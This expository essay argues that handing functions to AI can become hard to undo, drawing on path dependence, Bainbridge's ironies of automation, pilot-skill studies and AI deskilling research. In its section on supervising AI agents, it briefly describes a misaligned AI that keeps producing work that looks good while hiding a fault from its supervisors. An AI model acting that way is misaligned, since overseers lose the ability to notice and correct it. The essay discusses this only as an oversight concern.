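# Why Handing Functions to AI Can Become Hard to Undo

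## What makes a delegation hard to reverse

Delegation to AI means giving an automated system a function that people performed, or would have performed, such as checking tax returns, reading X-rays or writing software. Reversion means that people take the function back or return to an older, simpler system. Many delegations stay easy to reverse. For example, an office that has tried a chatbot for a month still employs everyone who answered the letters before. Others get harder to reverse the longer they last, because staff forget the work or leave, the firm sells the old equipment, and competitors who keep the AI take customers from anyone who gives it up. A process in which each step of delegation is harder to reverse than it was to take is called a ratchet.

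Ratchets matter for AI safety because people may discover a fault or an unintended goal in a system only after they have come to depend on it.

So far AI does a modest share of all work. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which relies on surveys of American workers, put the share of work hours spent using generative AI at 5.3% in August 2026. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) gave 6.3% for the previous quarter, so the share can fall as well as rise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is at the high end. By its own count, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Even there, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a review of internal data by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. ETV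 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion.

### The right to withdraw and the ability to do without

An organisation that delegates a function to AI usually keeps the formal right to withdraw the system, for example by cancelling a contract. Whether the work then gets done depends on the human fallback, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that could perform the function without the AI.

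Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe this gap with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully monitor. The standard model assumes that the principal has the bargaining power to offer the agent a take-it-or-leave-it contract. Wuttke and colleagues doubt that this holds for governments that use AI. Outside vendors and standardised tools already narrow the terms a government can set. Once AI has replaced the human experts, lost capability and sunk costs also limit the government's power to renegotiate or revoke the delegation. They expect "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency encourage wider use while hiding the loss of control.

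The evidence comes from a survey experiment in the United Kingdom. Respondents read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, run either by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed the AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made respondents feel less in control. Descriptions that stressed a structural risk, such as a dependence that the government could not reverse, sharply lowered both trust and perceived control. Because the experiment measured only reactions to the idea of irreversible delegation, it can't show how often agencies actually lose the capacity to go back.

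### A simple test for reverting

Some rough arithmetic helps to keep the different obstacles apart. Four quantities enter it:

- v is the yearly value of reverting, for instance the damage that a faulty system would otherwise go on doing.
- c is the yearly reversion penalty, the continuing loss borne by whoever works without the AI, especially while rivals keep it.
- T is the horizon, the number of years that the decision-maker takes into account.
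- R is the rebuild cost, the one-off cost in money and time of restoring a human fallback.

Reverting pays if

(v − c) × T > R.

A tax office, for example, might hand the checking of returns to an AI system and then find that the system makes costly mistakes. If, to use invented numbers, v is 10 million a year, c is 4 million a year and T is five years, the left side is (10 − 4) × 5 = 30 million. If the office still has most of its inspectors and could restore the old procedure for 20 million, it should revert. If the inspectors have retired and the rebuild cost has grown to 40 million, it should not, even though the AI is just as faulty as before. If R starts at 20 million and rises by 5 million a year, it reaches 30 million after two years, and reverting is no longer worthwhile.

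A high rebuild cost can still be worth paying if the horizon is long enough. At R = 40, the office in the example needs just under seven years to come out ahead. A high penalty is worse because it can make reversal a loss over any horizon. If c rises to 12 million, the office loses a net 2 million each year without the AI.

T is somewhat unreliable because it depends on who decides. An official who expects to move on in two years counts 12 million of gains where the office would count 30, so refuses to pay even the smaller rebuild cost. Rebuilding also takes time, and if training new inspectors takes three of the five years, only two years of benefit remain. A stricter version of the test would also discount future gains, as *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an annotated notebook on the literature, does when it compares the discounted value of switching with its cost. At a discount rate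 of 10% a year, five yearly gains of 6 million are worth about 23 million today. Even if those gains continued forever, they would be worth only 60 million today, so a rebuild cost above that would block reversion permanently.

Most of the mechanisms that make delegation hard to reverse raise R. Supervisors of an automated system lose the ability to take over from it. Workers lose skills they no longer practice, which is called deskilling, and newcomers may never acquire those skills because the AI did the work they would have learned from. Reliance and lost practice can reinforce each other, which makes R grow faster. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by doing and showing but never fully write down, is especially hard to recover once the people who had it are gone. Rebuilding equipment and workplaces around automation also raises R, and it raises c if the workload has meanwhile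 grown beyond what people could handle.

Competition mainly affects c. The law does too once the standard of care (the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional) includes using the AI, because a professional who works without it then risks being found negligent. Political and financial interests can affect both R and c. A supplier that lobbies against withdrawal makes it harder to get out, which counts towards R, but it may also persuade a government to penalise those who leave, which counts towards c.

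### Path dependence

Railway gauge, the distance between a track's rails, illustrates both costs in a case without AI. Converting a line costs money once. If a line converts alone, it also loses its connection with neighbouring lines, and that loss recurs every year. Railways are therefore reluctant to change gauge unless their neighbours do too, according to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history. New lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even where engineers preferred another.

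Economists speak of path dependence when the long-run outcome depends on early steps as well as on which option is better now. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the classic example, the layout of the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867 and spent the next six years improving it. The metal arms that struck the paper tended to jam, so he rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce jamming. Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival typewriters had no arms to jam, and some used a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

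David's explanation centers on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and which its teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Three conditions then combined. The first was "technical interrelatedness": a typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout. The second was economies of scale, since each additional QWERTY machine made the layout more attractive to learn, and more QWERTY typists in turn made the machines more attractive to buy. Third, the investment in training was "quasi-irreversible". Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a machine's keys became steadily cheaper, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

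Buyers and typists in this story were formally free to choose another keyboard, much like the minister who can cancel a contract. But a growing number of trained typists kept QWERTY in place, whereas a delegation to AI becomes hard to reverse partly because fewer people are still trained to do the work.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, treated the same idea more generally. His model is easiest to follow in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half lean towards A and half towards B, but each technology also pays off more for a buyer the more people have already adopted it, since technologies often improve with use. Suppose a buyer gains d from choosing the technology they lean towards,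 plus g for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. A buyer who leans towards B will still choose A once A's lead in adopters is greater than d/g. From then on every buyer chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

With d = 10 and g = 1 (again invented), a technology locks in once it leads by eleven adopters, and the chance order in which adopters arrive decides which technology reaches that lead. A subsidy of 3 for choosing B would still win back buyers who prefer B if it trailed by twelve, but not if it trailed by fourteen. This is why Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily shift an outcome once it has locked in.

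Arthur also imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers keep to one side, the rest do the same, and a small reward would not persuade any one driver to change back. In the terms of the reversion test, this driver's R is close to zero and c is enormous. Arthur's formal model is less informative about reversion because its buyers choose once and never switch. It explains why newcomers choose the leading technology, but not how hard it would be to leave it. It also assumes that nobody owns or prices the technologies, which is untrue of commercial AI.

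### The dispute over harmful lock-in

None of this shows that people get stuck with something bad. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the literature had conflated three situations. In the first, an early choice binds people for a long time but does no harm, as when a factory owner picks a power system knowing that it will shape the plant for decades. In the second, people regret the choice later, but they could not have known better when they made it, and no feasible change would now be worth making. Only the third involves an avoidable error, because people knew of a better, feasible path when they chose, or know of one now, and still fail to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the first two situations common and the third very difficult to establish.

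They add that old technology often stays in use for a good reason. It makes sense for a firm to keep inferior equipment as long as its running costs are lower than the full cost of the replacement. An AI system already in place has the same advantage over a human fallback that someone would have to pay to rebuild.

The keyboard is the test case. David repeated a claim from US Navy experiments in the 1940s that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If that is right, switching passes the reversion test for practically any time horizon, yet hardly anyone switched. David argues that this was because the costs and benefits fell on different parties. An employer who paid for the training would lose the investment when the typist took another job, and a typist who learned Dvorak would find few machines to use it on. Liebowitz and Margolis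 reply that the evidence for Dvorak is highly problematic, as they had argued in 1990.

The two sides never settled the dispute. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, called Liebowitz and Margolis's classification of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, returned to their challenge after lock-in arguments had been used in antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. The keyboard is therefore weak evidence of harmful lock-in. The sceptics accept that past choices can make a change expensive, but they dispute how often a better alternative was available.

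Suppose an agency delegates a function to AI for good reasons, a serious fault comes to light ten years later, and restoring the fallback would cost more than tolerating the fault. By the definition Liebowitz and Margolis use, this outcome is regrettable but not inefficient, even though the fault continues to do damage. The classification also depends on what the agency knew at the start. If it could foresee that the cost of rebuilding would rise, and there was a cheap way to keep the fallback, then letting the fallback go looks much more like the avoidable kind of error.

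### Dependence that people want to keep

A dependence can be good even when ending it would be very damaging. A city that gave up electricity would suffer ruinous losses, as would a society that gave up reading and writing, but hardly anyone wants to do either. In such cases v is close to zero, so it matters little in practice how large c and R have become.

One way to recognise an unwanted dependence is to imagine that the fallback were already restored and that everyone could revert at the same time. If people would still keep the AI, they benefit from depending on it. If they would drop it, they keep it now only because they would lose by reverting, or by reverting alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that v is 10 and c is 12, and that 9 of that 12 arises because rivals keep using the AI. A firm that reverts alone loses 2 a year, but if all the firms reverted together, each would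 gain 7. It is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to keep the AI, because no firm can do better by reverting alone.

A dependence can also change from wanted to unwanted. In the tax office, v might be 1 and c 4 for as long as the AI seems to work well, so nobody would think of going back or have much reason to notice R rising from 20 to 40. When the office discovers the fault and v jumps to 10, it can expect to gain 30 from reverting, which is less than the 40 that reverting would now take.

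## Why supervisors of automation lose the ability to take over

An organisation that delegates a function rarely dismisses everyone who used to perform it. The tax office in the earlier example would probably keep a few inspectors to watch the AI system and take over if it went wrong. Engineers set up the same arrangement decades ago in chemical plants, power stations and airliners, and psychologists have studied how well it works.

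### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic analysis is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She argues that a designer may regard human operators as unreliable and so automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators usually have to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

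Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, people lose their sense of how much to adjust and when, so a former expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a novice. It also becomes hard to tell whether a swing in the readings comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own clumsy correction. And operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

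Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which also fades. People easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their supervisors had acquired as manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

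Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, including what it is likely to do next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so they could build up this picture. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have time to do that.

People are also bad at monitoring. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem arises when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator. Bainbridge called supervising such a computer an impossible task, because the operator cannot check its decisions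 as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators who intervene every day stay in practice by doing the job. As the automation improves, they intervene less, and the company has to pay for the practice that the job no longer provides. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

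Bainbridge was mainly concerned with emergencies, in which an operator has seconds or minutes to take over. Reversion can be planned, which changes how much each loss matters. An operator can recover a picture of the process in half an hour, so losing it adds almost nothing to the rebuild cost R. Lost skill and knowledge add more because people need retraining. Teaching supervisors who never had the skill adds the most.

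Poor monitoring is harmful because it delays the discovery of a fault. In the tax office, reverting stopped being worthwhile after two years, so inspectors who noticed the fault only in the third year would be too late.

### Losing track of the situation

Researchers describe people in this position as "out of the loop". Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four consequences: people fail to notice changes that call for action, they trust the computer too much, their manual skills decay, and they lose situation awareness. Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

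Laboratory experiments can separate some of these problems, which are difficult to tell apart in a real accident. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought its most likely cause was a shift from working with information to passively receiving it.

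Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation on thirty students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes in time and received penalties for those they missed. Depending on the level, the computer carried out the student's decisions, suggested strategies, chose among them, or did everything. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute.

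While the automation worked, students completed the most tasks when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also reports on thirty subjects, found that people recovered worse from automation failures when they had been removed from carrying out the task. In a slide presentation, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley reported that people were slowest to recover when the system had let them queue tasks in advance. An organisation sees normal performance every day and recovery almost never, so it may well choose an arrangement that makes taking over harder.

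The slow recoveries must have come mostly from losing track of the situation, because a ten-minute trial is too short for anyone to forget a skill. Even a fully competent person can lose track on the first day. How far the results apply to other work is uncertain. The subjects were students playing something close to a video game, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of the degree of automation as somewhat mixed.

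Rebuilding awareness takes time that an emergency may not allow. Endsley gives the example of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia with a highly experienced crew. The pilots entered "R" into the flight computer to select the Rozo beacon. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and then several minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the right course but were still descending, apparently without realising how close the ground was, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

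### Misplaced trust

A supervisor who can still do the job may fail to step in because the system seems to be working. Complacency is failing to check the system because nothing has gone wrong so far. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without weighing other evidence, even evidence that contradicts it.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several experiments on how people use and monitor automation. Victor Riley gave students an automatic aid for sorting characters into letters and numbers, which they could switch on or off. The students did not use the aid less after it had failed. When he repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. In another experiment, forty students watched an automated system for faults while doing two other tasks by hand. Those who scored as more prone to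 complacency on a questionnaire were worse at monitoring.

The same review gives some reason to doubt that excessive trust is the main problem. Only 35% of Riley's students used the aid under normal conditions, and 50% when the workload was high. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley also analysed 143 incidents from an aviation reporting system and found that the most common reason pilots failed to monitor was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. Warning supervisors not to trust the system will therefore do little for those who are busy with other tasks.

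### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

The laboratory experiments are too short to show what years of supervising do to a skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

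The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation. In the most demanding condition, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised this way in normal flying. The pilots still flew quite well. During the approach, for example, hand flying added only a few errors, and the increase was not statistically significant. Speed control was less steady during the missed approach, when the pilots missed 6% of their speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 38% in the other.

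The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four set the wrong final approach course, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the errors that Casner and colleagues counted. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

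The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument faults, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many didn't follow it up. When the altimeter lagged, five of the sixteen never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. In the hardest case, the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, so every speed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All but one pilot flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose their lift. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one set it off thirteen times.

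These results fit an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. People in that experiment learned to fly on instruments and were tested again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills lasted, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. The evidence therefore supports Bainbridge's argument more strongly for thinking than for handling the controls, at least among pilots who had once learned to fly by hand.

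The NASA study can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, or that automation was the cause, because it had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation and nobody had tested the sixteen earlier in their careers. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only sixteen pilots, a 95% confidence interval would be wide, running from about 0.1 to 0.8. Following the computer's work closely may help pilots keep their skills, but it's also possible that weaker pilots are more easily distracted.

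### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic. The descent lasted about four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012), and all 228 people on board died. *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), explains that investigators had little hope of fully understanding the accident until they recovered the flight recorders in May 2011.

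AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's conclusions. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings temporarily disagreed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls, and "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the flight path.

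This closely matches the situation Bainbridge had described. A fault caused the automation to hand control back to pilots who had not been flying by hand and had very little time to work out what was wrong. According to the bureau, the pilots of Flight 447 did act, and their actions made things worse. Later writers sometimes overstate how helpless the crew was. *Human control of AI systems*, for example, describes the operators in this accident and at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as powerless to act when their systems failed.

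The investigation reconstructed the events in detail but could not establish whether a crew with more recent practice in hand flying would have saved the aircraft, because confusing readings and the captain's absence could also have contributed to the crash. Because it began with a crash, the investigation also left out crews who lost their speed readings and coped. One accident doesn't prove a trend, but Casner and colleagues also saw pilots have trouble when the same kind of sensor was blocked, which suggests that the difficulty was not limited to these two pilots.

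### Aviation's safety record

A defender of automation can accept all of this and still point out that flying became safer. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* recounts that aviation authorities and airlines pushed for automated flight systems because human error had contributed to so many accidents. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* credits automated aids with a significant improvement in aviation safety. If automation prevents far more crashes than pilots' lack of practice causes, deaths can fall even as manual skills weaken, and forcing pilots to give up their autopilots to maintain those skills would lead to more deaths.

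This is a good answer to the question of whether to automate, but it leaves open whether anyone could go back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline industry flying by hand would have 20 crashes a year. Automation prevents 17 of them, but out-of-practice crews cause 2 new ones by mishandling its failures, so the total falls to 5. If the industry then had to turn the automation off, crashes would rise above 20, perhaps to 30, because its pilots would no longer be used to flying by hand every day.

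In the terms of the reversion test, the industry's penalty for giving up the automation is at first 25 extra crashes a year. Retraining pilots would prevent 10 of these, and its cost is part of R. The other 15 would remain even if the pilots were highly skilled, because flying with the automation is safer. A better autopilot tends to increase both parts, since it prevents more crashes and leaves pilots with less practice. A good safety record is therefore a reason to keep the automation, but it may also be a sign that the automation has become harder to do without.

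As in the tax office, a serious fault may come to light only after supervisors have become less able to take over. To limit this risk, some rules require pilots to fly by hand now and then, even though doing so has a small disadvantage in normal operation.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing and testing a program. In office work, agents commonly do the work while a person monitors them and intervenes if something goes wrong. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's commentary, applies Bainbridge's paper to this arrangement.

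Policies often describe a supervisor as "in the loop" if the system needs their approval to proceed, or "on the loop" if it proceeds by itself while they watch. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that neither position guarantees an ability to intervene. The supervisor may not understand the system well enough or may be unable to follow every step, and automation bias may keep them from objecting. In high-frequency trading, no human is fast enough to intervene. Even the developers of AI systems based on large neural networks cannot trace how an input led to an output, and they may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished examining it.

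Wood and Rebera propose relying on human judgment, particularly in the armed forces. A well-trained soldier may know that a target is lawful and still see a reason not to attack that no rule would have covered. But they say this judgment comes from experience and training, and supervisors get less of that experience if the AI makes most of the decisions. For their proposal to work, supervisors would need the deliberate practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Like most writing on the supervision of AI agents, their work presents an argument without measuring how supervisors perform.

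Some of the evidence from aviation applies poorly to supervising AI agents. A manager who finds a fault in an agent's program can usually halt the agent and spend a day reading the code, while a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. Bainbridge thought that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Losing situation awareness should therefore be less dangerous in most office work than in a cockpit, though not where agents trade securities or control weapons.

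Monitoring is probably harder with AI agents than with earlier automation. An operator in a chemical plant can compare a temperature with its target value, but someone reviewing an agent's research plan, or thousands of lines of its code, often has nothing comparable to check it against. The autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected when its readings failed. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could keep producing work that looks good. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a misaligned AI cannot be relied on to do so.

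Her remark that plants rely on skills operators learned before automation may turn out to be the most important one for AI. Many of the people who now supervise coding agents learned to program before such agents existed. They may be able to take the work back fairly easily, but that is weak evidence that their successors could. Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills lasted in pilots who had mastered them before relying on automation, but they also warned that a change in pilot training could invalidate the finding.

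## What happens to skill when AI is taken away

The NASA researchers could not say how much skill their pilots had lost, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. Studies of AI have begun to make that kind of comparison. Some follow professionals before and after they use AI. Others randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then have everyone work without it.

Almost anyone does worse when a useful tool is taken away, and that does not by itself mean they have lost a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants could no longer do this work without the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton, but they had lost no skill of their own. In the reversion test, losing this kind of help counts towards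 the penalty c.

The rebuild cost R rises only if people do worse without the AI than if they had never used it. They may do worse because they lost the skill (deskilling) or because they never acquired it, which *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) calls "never-skilling". They may also have the skill but try less hard for a while after the AI is taken away. This drop in effort may pass without retraining, so it adds little to R.

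### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software draws a box around suspicious spots on the screen.

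*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling by AI. It covers 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that adenomas were found in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. If lost skill explains the whole drop, the doctors were missing about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found.

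Other doctors raised objections, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become less skilled.

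A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, though three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

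The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. They point to an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance while the software was on. Doctors who switch back and forth might carry this narrower way of searching into unaided colonoscopies, then drop it once the AI is gone for good. If so, the fall to 22.4% shows what to expect on a day when the software is down, and the Norwegian figures are a better guide to what happens when doctors give up AI permanently.

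The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI too little to get worse at working without it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to use it.

The researchers also counted different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, but in a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, the software mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, many of them 5 mm or less. If doctors had become worse at spotting only the smallest polyps, the decline would not have shown up in the Norwegian trial. This would also explain why Budzyń and colleagues saw no significant fall in advanced growths, though not why the total number of adenomas did not fall.

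The mix of doctors and patients also affects the results. The less experienced Norwegian doctors seemed to improve by more than four percentage points between the first phase and the last. But the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the improvement almost vanished (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). The group's patients were also older in the last phase, and older patients tend to have more polyps, so the age difference could still hide a small loss of skill.

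The Norwegian trial was too small to detect a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Their starting rate was 28.3%, so their true rate after withdrawal could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. The drop that Budzyń and colleagues found corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside the interval. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but they are compatible with a loss of four percentage points.

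A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years in which doctors had the software. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with experience over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill. So there is some evidence that experienced doctors search less well when they do colonoscopies without AI in between AI-assisted ones, but so far no good evidence that they stay worse after the AI is taken away.

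### Learning less with AI

There is stronger evidence that people who use AI can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 50% on average, and the others about 67%, according to *When AI performs, what remains?*. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

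None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill with it to lose. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them. The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills people need to check AI-written code. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of them had been programming for at least seven years. Experienced people also have to learn new tools, and relying on AI can keep them from doing so.

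How people used the assistant seemed to make a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who had the AI write the code, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz, depending on the pattern. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged between 65% and 86%. However, each pattern included only a few people. They also chose how to work, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

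*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) had reported something similar among nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in the exam, which they took without the tutor. They did not notice that they had learned less.

Such losses are not universal. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a trial with 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no significant difference to how much they learned. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which AI raised productivity while people were using it but had no significant effect on learning. Even so, employers cannot assume that staff who produce more with AI are also learning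 more.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied effort as well as skill in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved fraction problems, and one group could use an AI assistant that already had the answers. After twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used AI solved 57%, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

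Liu and colleagues' data selection exaggerated this gap. They removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions. But people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The control group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues applied the hurdle before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. This experiment gives the better estimate for fractions. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

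The loss in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Part of this gap may reflect how good people already were at fractions. Those who ignored the AI altogether solved 89%, far more than the control group, although they had practised under much the same conditions. They were probably better at fractions to begin with, and the pretest may not have detected this because it consisted of three easy problems.

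It is unclear what these people had lost. Deskilling is unlikely, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The AI users had had less practice than the control group, which had just worked through a series of problems unaided. They may also have been less willing to try. In all three experiments, the difference between the groups in skipped problems was about half as large as the difference in solved ones, so giving up could account for up to half of the loss. The rest was wrong answers, which can come from missed practice or from carelessness.

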